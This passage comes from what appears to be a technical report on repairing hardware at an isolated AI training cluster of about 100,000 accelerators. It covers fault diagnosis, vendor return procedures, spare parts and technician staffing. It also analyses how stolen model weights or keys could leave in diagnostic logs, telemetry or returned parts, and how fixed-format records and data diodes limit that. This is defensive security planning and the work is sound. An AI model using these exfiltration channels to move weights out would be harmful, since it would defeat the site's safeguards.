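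Another Meta tool addresses failures that spread. Each GPU in a large job belongs to several communication groups, so a stall in one group soon blocks others. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes rules that trace these stalls back to the first stalled operation. In one of the paper's two cases, the cause was a problem in the model's code.

A slow server is harder to notice than a stuck one. To find one, Salpekar and colleagues add up how long each GPU spends in shared operations. The slow GPU has the shortest total because it joins last, when the others are already waiting. *ARGUS* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, lists causes of slowness including overheated or throttled chips, weak links, and pauses while the Python programming language frees unused memory, which replacing hardware would not fix.

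Silent data corruption takes the longest to trace. Meta's investigations of the seven servers behind its numerical interruptions took between several hours and several days. Two healthy GPUs can give slightly different results on the same training task because rounding depends on the order of the additions. A small error from a faulty chip is hard to distinguish from these rounding differences.

Salpekar and colleagues remove variation between runs by using a short training job on a single server, with the same data each time and software methods that always give the same answer. They disable some of the optimisations that normally speed up training. After a fixed number of steps, they compare the saved state with that from other runs. Healthy servers should match exactly, so any difference points to a fault. The test can miss an intermittent fault if it doesn't occur during the run, or if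 it affects only the optimised code that the test switches off.

### Repeat failures and returns with no fault

Some servers return to service after repair and fail again. Kokolis and colleagues call these lemon nodes. The team searched each server's history for signs such as repeated removals from service, repair tickets and failed jobs, and found 40 lemon nodes across Meta's two clusters. The 24 on the larger cluster made up 1.2% of its servers but affected 13% of its daily jobs. At the same rate, a cluster of 12,500 servers would have 150 lemon nodes.

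More than 85% of the suspected lemon nodes failed a later test. GPUs were the most common cause, at 28%, followed by ordinary memory modules at 21% and PCIe faults at 15%. Detecting lemon nodes cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%. The phone maker vivo, which has a cluster of several thousand GPUs, also found that machines that have failed before are more likely to fail again, even after repair, so it excludes them from large training runs (*BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report*, 2025).

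A repair can fail because it clears a symptom without removing the cause, or because the technician swaps the wrong part. If a technician at an isolated site guesses wrong, a good part leaves the racks, a new one comes in, and the fault remains.

Sometimes the vendor tests a returned part and finds nothing wrong. Exxact's *No Trouble Found RMA* counts 135 such cases among its support tickets but doesn't give the total number of returns. In at least 65, the fault was intermittent or depended on the customer's workload, power or cabling. In others, the cause was a software setting, or the customer had already fixed the problem by reseating a card or changing a cable. Exxact usually sent the part back unchanged, and some customers returned the same system again. The products it names are mostly workstation and smaller server GPUs, so the mix of causes in a training cluster could differ.

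Dell's *PowerEdge* case notes describe a server whose log was full of Xid errors although its GPU passed the field diagnostic. The errors stopped when the customer disabled the software that draws the desktop. If the customer had been at an isolated site and had sent in the GPU, it would have crossed the site boundary twice because of a software problem.

### What the vendor asks for

A vendor wants evidence that a part is faulty before approving a return. In a 2023 edition of its *RMA Process*, NVIDIA asks for the field diagnostic log and a "bug report", a collection of system data that a script gathers on the server. A missing file may delay the return. If the GPU passes the diagnostic, or the fault prevents the test from running, the customer should show that the fault follows the GPU to another machine.

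Rodriguez explains in *HGX2 Field Diagnostics Tool* that technicians can't easily remove the GPUs from a training server's chassis to test them elsewhere, so Exxact relies on the diagnostic tool.

NVIDIA also asks which application was running, how often the fault occurs, and how to reproduce it step by step. Its current guidelines add the software framework, version numbers and, if possible, links to the source code. An isolated site can't share this information freely, because exact instructions for reproducing a fault in a training run could reveal the research and software behind the model.

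### What the files contain

The bug report is the easiest file to check. NVIDIA's *Xid Errors* describes it as a single compressed text file, which the customer can open. It includes system messages, a list of connected devices and the status of each GPU. Even a short entry can reveal something about the work. For example, the Xid message in Dell's case notes includes the name of the program that was running.

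The standard report for Blackwell GPUs leaves out much of what engineers need. Google Cloud's *Generate NVIDIA bug report for Blackwell GPUs* tells customers to install another NVIDIA package first, which adds to the report the state of the links between GPUs, values from the GPU's internal registers and raw diagnostic data from its firmware. A reviewer can read the ordinary text but would struggle to judge the register values or raw firmware data.

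NVIDIA's nvdebug tool collects logs for a whole server from its operating system and its management controller, a small separate computer that monitors the server. NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide* lists device certificates, firmware measurements and hardware dumps among the contents. These identify individual machines and could help an attacker work out which firmware weaknesses to try. One sample collection in NVIDIA's *NVDebug Runtime Examples* has 326 files in 53 folders.

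Some of the files contain binary data. NVIDIA's *The nvdebug Command-Line Interface* describes an option that decodes it, but a reviewer who uses that option relies on the vendor's decoder to show everything the data contains.

It is less clear how much of the field diagnostic's log a customer can read. In its return instructions, NVIDIA tells customers only to include the log. In *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize*, a forum post about a small desktop system, a customer quoted an error from one of the diagnostic's log files, so at least part of the output was readable. The vendor may still need to interpret the main test results.

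None of these tools appears to need an internet connection. The bug-report script runs on the server itself, as does nvdebug in its local mode, although that mode can miss data from the management controller. Under Exxact's instructions, the operator starts the field diagnostic from a USB stick. The site still has to bring in this vendor software and inspect each new version, because Dell stresses that the operator must use the latest correct version for the GPU.

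Running the field diagnostic can also require weakening the server's security. Exxact tells users of one version to turn off Secure Boot, which blocks unsigned software at startup, and the IOMMU, which limits the memory that each device can reach. The desktop user in the forum post couldn't turn off Secure Boot because the broken GPU produced no picture, so the diagnostic couldn't run. A careful site would disconnect the server from the training network and remove its drives before the test, then check the firmware before reconnecting it.

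### Getting a log out

NVIDIA's return process is designed for customers who can upload files to its website. An isolated site would need a more restricted way to send data, and the simplest starting point is a short record in a fixed format. It could contain the part's model and serial number, the driver version, the Xid codes, the number of remapped rows, the failure flags and the field diagnostic result. Each entry would be a number within set limits or a choice from a list.

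A size limit then makes the record a poor way to steal weights. Suppose the site exports a record for each of 25 accelerator faults a day, the top of the range from the published data. At an illustrative 2 kilobytes each, an attacker who controlled every byte would need more than 50,000 years to get out a terabyte. With full log bundles of 50 megabytes, the same attacker would need

1,000,000 MB / (25 × 50 MB) = 800 days,

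or a little over two years. The SL5 draft assumes an attacker who has years to spend.

Size limits don't protect small secrets such as a 256-bit encryption key, which takes up only 32 bytes and would fit in a comment field. The record should therefore contain no free text, and its times and temperatures should be rounded, since their last digits could carry a hidden message. A separate computer should fill in the record from the raw log, because an attacker may control the faulty server.

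People can review records like these, since 25 a day at five minutes each would take about two hours. Full bundles of 326 files each would add up to 8,150 files a day, and reviewing them at one minute per file would occupy 17 people full-time. A tired reviewer is also unlikely to notice a few altered numbers, so the fixed format has to be the main safeguard.

The approved record can leave through a data diode, a link with a transmitter inside the site and only a receiver outside. The diode stops outsiders from sending commands in over the link, but it doesn't restrict what goes out, so the site relies on the format, the size limit and the review for that. The vendor's reply, such as a return number, has to arrive by another route.

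Vendors may not accept so little evidence. Nscale, a cloud provider, asks customers for logs from both the operating system and the management controller, and discourages partial collections. NVIDIA's collector can be limited to selected logs, so a smaller bundle is technically possible, but the site would have to agree on its contents with the vendor before the first failure.

### Working without live telemetry

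Live telemetry would let the vendor's engineers watch a fault as it develops, but it is so large that stolen model weights could be hidden in the exported data. Meta's fault-finding tool typically keeps less than one megabyte of data per GPU. Even so, one copy of that data from 100,000 GPUs could approach 100 gigabytes, and ten copies could hold nearly a terabyte of stolen weights.

In an isolated cluster, the vendor's engineers lose the chance to ask for one more measurement. Resetting a GPU clears its hardware and software state, and the server may be back in use by the time a question has passed through review. This most affects the diagnosis of intermittent faults, because their cause may be visible only while the fault is happening.

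Losing contact with the vendor does the most harm when the hardware is new. Kokolis and colleagues say that working closely with NVIDIA helped them debug unfamiliar failures and develop new health checks. A driver bug caused one peak in failures on their larger cluster. A site without vendor contact might respond to such a bug by replacing many healthy GPUs.

Everyday faults are less of a problem, since Meta's tools for stuck jobs and silent corruption run on the operator's own systems. For other faults, a site could give the vendor full access to a small test cluster outside the isolation boundary, with the same hardware but no secrets. This would help with driver and firmware bugs, which the vendor can reproduce on any similar machine, but much less with a defect in a single chip.

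## From failed part to vendor return

Even after diagnosis identifies a suspect part, the repair can take several attempts. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at Google. A machine with a suspected fault goes offline for many hours of tests. If the machine fails, software chooses the part most likely to be at fault and an action to try, such as reseating the part (unplugging it and plugging it back in). A technician does this, and the machine is tested again. The cycle repeats until the machine passes. After too many failed rounds, expert technicians take over the diagnosis.

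Each machine has more than 100 field-replaceable units, so guessing which one failed would be expensive. Google's newest diagnostic software is a neural network that works from a map of the machine's parts and their connections. More than 95% of the parts it flags are faulty. Compared with hand-written rules, it cut downtime by 18.3% on GPU machines and 16.1% on TPU machines. An isolated site would find it hard to build something similar, because even Google, which runs the software in more than 50 clusters, can take over a year to collect enough data on a new type of machine.

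Operators try simple remedies first. *Guard* (2026) describes a series of increasingly invasive steps, with a health check after each. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the steps run from a reboot through a power cycle to handing the server to the vendor. For single GPU cards, NVIDIA asks customers to check the power cables, reseat the card and try a known-good card in its place before requesting a return. Rebooting and reseating send nothing across the boundary, so an isolated site has more reason than most to try them all first.

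### Getting a return approved

If those remedies fail, the operator opens a support case with the company responsible for the warranty, which is NVIDIA for its own DGX servers. Many clusters use servers from other makers. For these, NVIDIA's *Enterprise Solution Support Terms and Conditions* (2025) state that NVIDIA helps find the fault, but the customer must return a bad GPU or processor through the server maker. The part may then pass through two companies' depots.

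How a failed part gets replaced isn't obvious even to buyers. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Support process for GPU failure in HGX system*, ugurbas asked whether a failed GPU in an eight-GPU server is returned by post or replaced on site by an NVIDIA representative. The public reply was to open a support case and ask there.

NVIDIA starts a return only after one of its engineers has checked the customer's contract and confirmed by troubleshooting that the part needs replacing. Response time depends on how much the fault harms the customer's business. Under NVIDIA's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023), a fault that halts the business gets a first response within an hour on the more expensive plans. One failed server in a cluster with spares would probably count as a moderate problem, which gets a response within four business hours on those plans and one business day on the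 standard plan.

These terms are for ordinary customers. A buyer of 100,000 accelerators would negotiate its own contract, and would need to, because parts of the standard terms conflict with isolation. DGX customers agree to give NVIDIA whatever access it reasonably needs, including internet connections to the servers and entry to the building. The 2025 terms require both parties to agree to remote access, but they also let NVIDIA audit the customer's inventory on site, which would bring in vendor staff even when nothing is broken.

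### The replacement arrives first

After approving a return, NVIDIA ships the replacement by the next business day, often before the old part has left. Some customers can pay for delivery within four hours. Once the replacement arrives, the customer has ten days to hand the old part to the carrier, in packaging NVIDIA supplies. If the customer misses that deadline, NVIDIA treats the replacement as a sale and bills the customer at its current list price, unless it has agreed in writing to extend the deadline or waive the return.

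The ten-day return deadline starts when the new part is delivered. That is enough time for a quick inspection of the old part, but if the site spent a week inspecting the new part before installing it, technicians would have three days left to remove, clear and pack the old one. At an illustrative ten returns a day, a site would have at most 100 parts waiting to leave.

Keeping spares on site removes most of this pressure. The technician fits a spare straight away, and the site later inspects the vendor's replacement and stores it as the new spare. NVIDIA's *Value Add Support Services* include DGX system spares, which the customer buys and manages.

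A site without the right spare has to wait for the part and then for an engineer. According to NVIDIA's *Enterprise Support and Services User Guide*, NVIDIA sends its engineer only once the customer has the replacement. On the fastest service, the engineer arrives within four hours after the diagnostic test ends. For networking hardware on the next-business-day service, the customer must finish the diagnosis by 3 PM or wait two business days. NVIDIA also warns that setting up on-site service in a new location can take up to eight weeks, so a new site should arrange it well before the first machine fails.

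### Who may replace what

The vendor decides which parts customers may replace. The *DGX B300 Service Manual* (NVIDIA, 2025) lists those that owners of this eight-GPU server may replace: memory modules, drives, power supplies, fans, the remote-management module and the bay that holds a BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors. GPUs are not on the list. For the rack-scale DGX GB200, NVIDIA (2025) lists only power supplies, their management modules and cache drives as customer-replaceable.

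Lenovo, which also builds rack-scale systems with NVIDIA's chips, has similar rules about who may replace which parts. Its *Hardware replacement procedures* requires a trained technician to replace a boot drive, an NVLink switch tray or a manifold (a pipe that distributes coolant), but not a power supply.

A trained technician can work for Lenovo or for the customer. Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray* assigns the specialist tools to either Lenovo's service staff or a "self-maintainer", a customer that does its own servicing. Self-maintenance suits an isolated site because the site can vet its own staff once and use them for every repair. NVIDIA's published DGX terms are stricter. They void support if a customer removes the original hardware case while servicing a machine, which could also discourage a site from opening equipment to inspect it.

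The person a vendor sends may work for another company. NVIDIA, for example, delivers some services through authorised providers or agents. Its published services don't include engineers stationed permanently at a customer's site. Its technical account managers work remotely, although the premium version of the service allows some visits. A very large customer might be able to negotiate for resident engineers, so that a few familiar people would do the work instead of many different visitors.

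### What leaves with a broken accelerator

The unit that the vendor wants back determines what else leaves with a broken accelerator. NVIDIA can choose to replace either a part of a DGX system or the whole system.

| Unit | Accelerators | Drives | Network cards | Management controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPU module | 1 | None | None | None |
| Eight-GPU baseboard | 8 | None | On some models | Usually one for the GPUs |
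| GB200 compute tray | 4 | 5, which technicians should remove first | 4 standard cards and 2 BlueField-3 cards | At least 4 |

A single module is the easiest unit to control, because it contains little besides the GPU, its memory and its firmware. A baseboard holds eight GPUs and the links between them, so returning a whole baseboard because one GPU failed also sends away seven working ones. The server's main drives and processors sit elsewhere in the chassis and can stay behind.

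A rack-scale compute tray is a complete computer. NVIDIA's *Hardware* page for the GB200 lists four GPUs, two CPUs, four 3.84-terabyte cache drives and a 1.92-terabyte boot drive in each tray. The drives hold 17.28 terabytes in total, enough for a complete set of frontier model weights if those take up a few terabytes. The tray has two management controllers, plus one on each BlueField-3. The newer GB300 tray has only one BlueField-3, according to NVIDIA's *Manual Addition of GB200/GB300 Rack Entries*.

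Lenovo tells technicians to take out the drives before returning a tray. That removes the most obvious place for stolen data, but the tray still leaves the site with its network cards, management controllers and three healthy GPUs.

A technician can sometimes open the tray and replace a smaller unit. Lenovo's *GB200-NVL4 board replacement* covers a related design in which the four-GPU board comes out by itself, so the network cards and drives stay on site. Following Lenovo's *Remove the water loop*, the technician detaches the cooling plates from the chips, fixes them to a bracket and cleans off the old heat-conducting material with alcohol. This work is more delicate: only a trained technician may do it, and a mistake could ruin the board. An isolated site might still prefer it to shipping a complete computer.

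Switches raise the same problem. An NVL72 rack has nine NVLink switch trays, each with its own operating system and management controller.

### Draining a liquid-cooled tray

In an air-cooled server, a technician can pull most parts after disconnecting the power and cables. A liquid-cooled tray also has coolant inside it, which has to come out before the tray can travel. Lenovo sets out the procedure step by step:

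1. Switch off the tray, disconnect it, slide it onto a mechanical lift and cap its connectors.
2. Attach a drain hose at one end of the cooling circuit and an air compressor at the other, and blow the coolant out at 25 psi for about five minutes.
3. Flush the circuit with nitrogen and leave it filled at 25 psi.
4. Attach a tag with the date and time, the technician's name, the pressure and the type of coolant.
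5. Seal the tray in a bag, apply Lenovo's tamper label and pack it in a padded carton, with no more than four cartons to a pallet.

The replacement tray needs coolant and a pump to fill it, according to the equipment list in Lenovo's *Install compute tray*. Lenovo's *Remove an NVLink switch tray* lists much the same equipment for switch trays.

All this equipment has to cross the boundary at least once. A site that bought its own compressors, pumps and hoses could keep them inside permanently, but it would still need to bring in fresh coolant and nitrogen cylinders and dispose of the waste coolant. The tag is also a small security risk, because every tray leaves with the name of someone who has access to the cluster. A staff number could replace the name if Lenovo accepted it.

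Some cooling repairs are easier. ServeTheHome, a website about server hardware, found that the cooling unit in each liquid-cooled rack at Colossus, xAI's cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs in Memphis, has spare pumps and power supplies. Technicians can replace a failed pump or power supply without shutting down the rack.

### Retesting, and the trip to the depot

After a repair, the operator tests the server before giving it work. NVIDIA recommends a stress test that takes about 20 minutes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a stricter policy, used on several clusters with thousands of GPUs. Every repaired server must pass a test of two to two and a half hours that loads the GPUs, the processor and the connections between them, and the operators track servers that fail repeatedly with a two-strike rule for each health check. The longer test takes more machine time but may catch a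 bad repair that would otherwise stop the whole training run.

Meanwhile the old part goes to the vendor. NVIDIA pays for shipping in both directions if the customer uses an approved carrier and the goods have export clearance. An isolated site that wanted its own guarded transport would probably have to pay for it.

At the depot, NVIDIA tries to reproduce the customer's failure and find its root cause, so its staff may power up the part and test it. NVIDIA then repairs or replaces it. If neither is possible, the customer gets a refund or credit for the price paid. Under the DGX terms, NVIDIA may use refurbished parts in repairs. A part from an isolated site could therefore end up in another customer's machine, and the site could receive a replacement that another customer has already used.

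### Repair times, and the vendor's share of the work

Published repair times are scarce, and no operator of a cluster near 100,000 accelerators appears to have released any. *SIGMA* (2025), a Microsoft Research paper, gives one of the few detailed accounts, for a cluster of 2,144 accelerators of a new type. Faulty servers there took an average of 116 hours to return to service at first. The average fell to 12 hours after the team automated diagnosis, repair requests and testing, partly by connecting its software to Microsoft's internal repair systems. An isolated cluster can't connect to an outside repair system, so it would need to run its own.

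IBM has published the most useful evidence on how operators and vendors divide the work. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a failure rate of 2% to 5% of servers a month, which appears to come from *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024). IBM reports that over two years, about 2% of its servers crashed in an average month, and 5% in the worst case. The main cause was GPU baseboard failure, followed by faults in the links and switches between GPUs. In both cases IBM had to take the system out of the cluster, and the vendor usually did the repair. IBM's own staff replaced ordinary memory modules, which got servers back into service sooner.

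IBM doesn't say what share of the crashes went to the vendor. Its rate also excludes hardware faults that didn't crash the server. In one such case, a power fault in a single server made a job on 768 GPUs run nearly three times slower. Many other problems needed no parts. The most common was a slow connection between a processor and its GPUs, and a reset fixed it at least 95% of the time.

For a cluster of 12,500 servers, 2% a month is 250 crashes, or about eight a day, and 5% is about 21 a day. The number of crashed servers out of service at any moment is the daily number of crashes multiplied by the days each repair takes:

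8.2 crashes a day × 4.8 days ≈ 40 servers.

This estimate uses Microsoft's slower repair time. If repairs took 12 hours, about four servers would be out at a time. Even if security checks stretched every repair to four weeks, about 230 servers, or 1.8% of the cluster, would be out at the average failure rate, and about 4.6% at IBM's worst monthly rate. IBM keeps roughly 10% of its servers in reserve so that a training job can restart with the same number of GPUs after a failure. That reserve would easily cover slow repairs of crashed servers, though the milder faults would also use some of it.

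Slow repair is therefore acceptable if the site has enough working servers in reserve. A reserve of 10%, or 10,000 accelerators, is expensive, but it lets the site inspect parts and schedule technicians without delaying the training run.

### The cost of keeping parts

Ordinary support terms encourage customers to return failed parts promptly. The customer pays nothing for the repair or shipping, and receives a replacement before returning the old part. A customer who keeps the old part pays list price for the replacement. Failing to return parts can also excuse NVIDIA from some of its other obligations. The vendor can use a returned part to investigate a design fault, and perhaps use it in a future repair.

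An isolated site has the opposite interest, because a part that never leaves can't reveal anything to an outsider. The cost of keeping everything depends heavily on the unit of replacement. At Delta's replacement rate for H100s, about 0.8% a year, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators in four-GPU trays would need 800 new accelerators each year. If each failure was in a different tray and the site kept the whole tray, it would have to buy

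800 / 25,000 = 3.2%

of its trays again every year, and 2,400 healthy GPUs would leave service along with the 800 bad ones. With eight-GPU baseboards, the share would be 6.4%. If technicians could replace single modules, it would be the original 0.8%. Delta's rate is very uncertain, so the true cost could be several times higher or lower. NVIDIA sells services that let customers keep certain parts that may hold sensitive data, but an isolated site would also save money by choosing hardware that its own technicians can take apart.

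## How many parts and working hours a day of repair takes

A site with 100,000 accelerators would replace about 20 parts on an average day, though six to 53 is plausible. About five of the 20 would be drives or other parts with ordinary data storage. The repair work would occupy around 30 technicians. These estimates combine field studies of uneven quality with assumptions, mostly about labour.

### What there is to break

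The estimates assume 12,500 eight-GPU servers like those in Lablup's B200 cluster. Each server has eight ports for training traffic and a separate connection for storage. With one network card for each port and storage connection, the site has 112,500 cards. Each server has 2 tebibytes of ordinary memory, or 32 modules of 64 gigabytes, so the site has 400,000 modules.

NVIDIA's GB200 trays have five drives for every four accelerators. At that ratio, 100,000 accelerators would have 125,000 drives. Shared storage would add about 30,000 more, assuming 15-terabyte drives and nearly 400 pebibytes in total, which is scaled up from the 2 pebibytes that Lablup's cluster has for 504 GPUs.

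A three-tier network has about 300,000 links, and with 64-port switches it needs about 7,800 switches. Assuming six power supplies per server, the cluster has 75,000 power supplies.

### Accelerators and drives

Some of the nine to 25 accelerator faults a day clear without a repair. Kim and colleagues cite two figures for the share of failures that a restart on the same hardware resolves, 22.7% and 73%. Applying the larger share to nine faults leaves 2.4 replacements a day, and applying the smaller share to 25 leaves 19.3. The other two combinations both give about seven, which is the central estimate.

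Both shares cover every kind of failure, so they fit accelerators only roughly. They also leave out faults that need a reset or a built-in memory repair but no new part. For Lablup's ten failures with a GPU error code, the recommended action was to restart the program in two cases, reset the GPU in six and reboot the server in two. Immediate replacement was not recommended for any of them, so 19.3 is probably too high. The low case is close to the replacement rate of Delta's H100s, about two a day at this scale.

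*NVMe SSD Failures in the Field* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) has the best data on drives. It covers more than a million of Alibaba's NVMe drives, the fast solid-state type that training servers use. Annual replacement rates for the 22 models ranged from 0.26% to 3.27%, with an average of 0.98% and a median of 0.69%. The most common model held 3.84 terabytes, the same as a GB200 cache drive, and had a rate of 1.12%.

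At the average rate, 155,000 drives need 4.2 replacements a day. Alibaba's drives were in storage servers in 2019 and 2020, so a training cluster's drives may wear differently. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, drives caused 30 interruptions, equivalent to 1.3 a day at 100,000 GPUs. That is close to the low case, but it includes only drives that stopped training.

An older paper, *A Study of SSD Reliability in Large Scale Enterprise Storage Deployments* (Maneas, Mahdaviani and colleagues, 2020), found much lower rates among almost 1.4 million solid-state drives in NetApp storage systems. Its figures add up to about 0.17% of drives replaced a year, and a third of those replacements were preventive. Lu and colleagues compared the two fleets and concluded that NVMe drives really do fail more often.

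A site that kept its bulk data on hard drives would have to rely on general data-centre figures for their failure rate. The storage company Backblaze was monitoring 341,664 drives at the end of 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cloud storage company releases its 2025 hard drive reliability report*, 1.36% of its hard drives failed that year.

Slow drives could lead to more replacements than dead ones. Lu and colleagues found that 1.41% of Alibaba's NVMe drives became abnormally slow during four months of monitoring, but only 0.22% of those slow drives went on to fail outright. A training site that replaced every slow drive would pull another 18 a day, more than four times the number in the central estimate, so it would be well worth restarting or reformatting a slow drive before replacing it.

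### Network cards, transceivers and cables

Most network card repairs don't end with a new card. *From ASIC to Fleet* (Gupta, Duyck and colleagues, 2026) compares Meta's own network card with a vendor's card in the same type of server. Repairs led to a swap 2.9% of the time for Meta's card and 6.7% of the time for the vendor's. Excluding two known software and compatibility problems, Meta's cards had 0.2 to 0.9 failures a month per 1,000 servers.

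Two servers share each card in Meta's latest design. At the same rate per card, a site with 112,500 cards would have 1.5 to 6.7 card repairs a day, but fewer than one swap every two days. The low case uses the bottom of both ranges, or 0.04 swaps a day.

These cards are for general servers, though, and cards that carry training traffic may fail more often. Meta's Llama 3 run had seven interruptions from network cards, equivalent to 0.8 a day at 100,000 GPUs. *SHIFT* (2025), a paper on network faults, reports that Alibaba attributes 9.1% of its training failures to network cards. At 29 interruptions a day, that would be 2.6 from network cards. Lablup quotes a ByteDance breakdown with a lower share, 5.7%. The central case uses the Llama 3 figure and the high case uses Alibaba's. Both assume that each of these failures requires a replacement card.

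For transceivers and cables, the most useful figure is again from Alibaba. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* quotes a failure rate of 0.057% a month for links between a network card and its first switch. If all 300,000 links failed at that rate, the site would have

300,000 × 0.00057 × 12 / 365 ≈ 5.6 link failures a day.

*SHIFT* allows a rough check. Alibaba attributes 6.7% of its training failures to optical parts, which is about 1.9 a day if there are 29 interruptions a day. Most of those failures are probably on the links between servers and their first switches, because traffic can usually be rerouted around a broken link deeper in the network. Those first links make up a third of all links, so tripling the figure gives about 5.8 optical failures a day across the whole network. The agreement with the earlier estimate is encouraging, although both numbers come from Alibaba.

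In the high case, technicians replace 11.2 transceivers a day because they can't tell which end of a link is faulty and replace both. The low case of 1.5 a day comes from Meta's count of interruptions from switches and cables.

*MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) cites a calculation that if each link between a card and a switch lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail within half an hour. That means 55 link failures a day, nearly twice Meta's rate of interruptions from all causes, so links in a well-run cluster must last far longer than five years.

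Links often drop out briefly. *Ordered Chaos* (2026) cites between 5,000 and 60,000 of these "flaps" a day in production AI clusters. If one flap in a thousand led to a swap, the upper figure would mean 60 swaps a day, so technicians need a strict rule for when to replace a part on a flapping link. One faulty transceiver can also cause several flaps. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) describes a 50,000-GPU job at OpenAI in which a glitch in a single switch transceiver dropped four links in quick succession.

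New clusters probably have more link problems. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) warns that dust from the construction site can get into optical connectors and cause link flaps or dead links. Cleaning the connector may be enough to fix these.

### The parts with the weakest data

The estimates for memory modules, power supplies and server boards start from counts of interruptions. Llama 3's training run had two from ordinary memory, three from power supplies, and six from server chassis, expansion boards and processors. These counts are too small to give a precise rate even for interruptions. With six events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third of the observed rate to twice it.

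Interruption counts also leave out many replacements, such as when a power supply fails in a server that has a spare, or when technicians replace a memory module because of frequent correctable errors before it causes a crash. The central and high rates for these two parts are therefore assumptions: 0.05% and 0.2% a year for memory modules, and 0.5% and 1% a year for power supplies.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* quotes Alibaba's rate of critical errors and crashes in switches, 0.051% a month. If each one led to a replacement, the cluster would need a new switch about every eight days.

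### The daily total

| Part | Installed | Replaced per year: low, central, high | Per day: low | Central | High | Keeps data without power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 100,000 | 0.9%, 2.6%, 7.0% | 2.4 | 7.0 | 19.3 | Firmware |
| Drives | 155,000 | 0.26%, 0.98%, 3.27% | 1.1 | 4.2 | 13.9 | Yes |
| Memory modules | 400,000 | 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.2 | Very little |
| Network cards | 112,500 | 0.01%, 0.26%, 0.86% | 0.04 | 0.8 | 2.6 | Firmware |
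| Transceivers and cables | 300,000 links | 0.19%, 0.68%, 1.37% | 1.5 | 5.6 | 11.2 | Very little |
| Server boards and processors | 12,500 servers | 0.7%, 2.0%, 4.3% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Switches | 7,800 | 0.61% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Power supplies | 75,000 | 0.17%, 0.5%, 1.0% | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.1 | Very little |
| **Total** | | | **6** | **20** | **53** | |

The high total is unlikely, because every part would have to do badly at once.

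The number of data-bearing parts depends on whether firmware memory counts as data storage. Drives, boards and switches have storage meant for files or logs. Accelerators and network cards have smaller memories for their own firmware, and an attacker might be able to write to those memories.

| Data-bearing parts replaced | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives, boards and switches, per day | 1.4 | 5 | 16 |
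| Per month | 40 | 150 | 470 |
| Per year | 500 | 1,800 | 5,700 |
| With accelerators and network cards, per day | 4 | 13 | 37 |
| Per month | 120 | 390 | 1,140 |
| Per year | 1,400 | 4,700 | 13,700 |

If the vendor insists on whole trays or baseboards, the number of items in the table stays the same, but each one contains more to inspect.

### Technician hours

This estimate assumes that replacing an accelerator, server board or switch takes two technicians four hours each, or eight working hours in total, including draining coolant, lifting the tray, paperwork and retesting. It assumes one working hour to replace a drive, memory module, network card, transceiver or power supply. Both figures exclude time for escorts and security checks.

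Technicians also make many visits that don't end in a swap. They reseat cards, clean fibre connectors and sometimes find nothing wrong. Gupta and colleagues found that reseating solved the problem in 63.2% of attempts with Meta's card and 38.8% with the vendor's. Automated diagnosis identified the right cause less than half the time for either card. Allowing two such visits per swap, at an hour each, the central case comes to

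7.8 × 8 + 12.1 × 1 + 40 × 1 ≈ 114 working hours a day.

A technician might spend six hours of each shift on repairs and work 220 shifts a year. The site then needs

114 / 6 × 365 / 220 ≈ 32 technicians.

The low case needs ten people and the high case needs 84. Keeping two people on duty around the clock also takes at least about ten, and a site spread over several buildings would need more, however reliable its hardware was.

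Two visits per swap may be too few. Gupta and colleagues' swap rates imply 15 to 34 repairs for every new network card, though software can complete some of those without a visit. With ten visits per swap across all parts, the site would need 76 technicians instead of 32.

The estimate of 32 technicians leaves out other staff who work on repairs, as well as the people who maintain the building's power and cooling. *NVMe and PCIe SSD Monitoring in Hyperscale Data Centers* (2020) describes how reliability engineers take the affected server out of its cluster and operations engineers look for the cause before a technician replaces the drive. A campus's total headcount is a poor check on the estimate because it also includes guards, electricians and managers.

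Even for a site that costs billions of dollars, 32 technicians may be hard to hire because the labour market is tight. Killian (2026), in *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*, reports a shortage of skilled workers in data-centre construction, and repair needs some of the same skills, such as handling fibre and cooling pipes. Security vetting further limits whom an isolated site can hire.

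Working hours are a poor guide to how long a repair takes from start to finish. At Meta, network-card repairs took an average of 125.5 hours with its own card and 197.9 hours with the vendor's, and most of that time was presumably spent waiting. If every replacement took that long, about 100 to 165 replacements would be open at any moment.

### Bad days and bad batches

If parts failed independently and at a steady rate, the number of replacements each day would follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, or about 4.5 for a mean of 20. About 95% of days would have between 12 and 29 replacements, and around three days a year would have 32 or more. Monthly totals would vary proportionally less, usually staying within 8% of 605. A team that could handle 30 replacements a day would rarely fall far behind.

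Real drives don't fail independently. Maneas and colleagues studied RAID groups, sets of drives that protect each other's data, and found that when a group had more than one replacement, 46% of the later ones came within a day of the one before. Two failures falling at random in the study's two and a half years would be that close together only about 0.2% of the time. Lu and colleagues found that failures in the same server bunch together even more strongly for NVMe drives than for older types.

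Shared firmware is one reason. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a serious bug in NVMe firmware put drives into read-only mode. Salpekar and colleagues list it as one of the two main PCIe problems. PCIe problems had been negligible in the previous version of the job but grew to 18% of interruptions. They don't say how many drives the bug affected.

Drives of the same model can all run the same firmware, and drives installed together reach the same age and amount of use at about the same time. A firmware bug triggered by age or use can therefore make many drives fail within days. If a bug disabled 1% of the site's 155,000 drives in a week, technicians would have 1,550 extra drives to deal with, or about 221 a day on top of the usual four. At an hour each, the extra drives would take nearly twice as much work as all the normal repairs. They would also be hard to wipe, because data on a read-only drive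 can't be overwritten.

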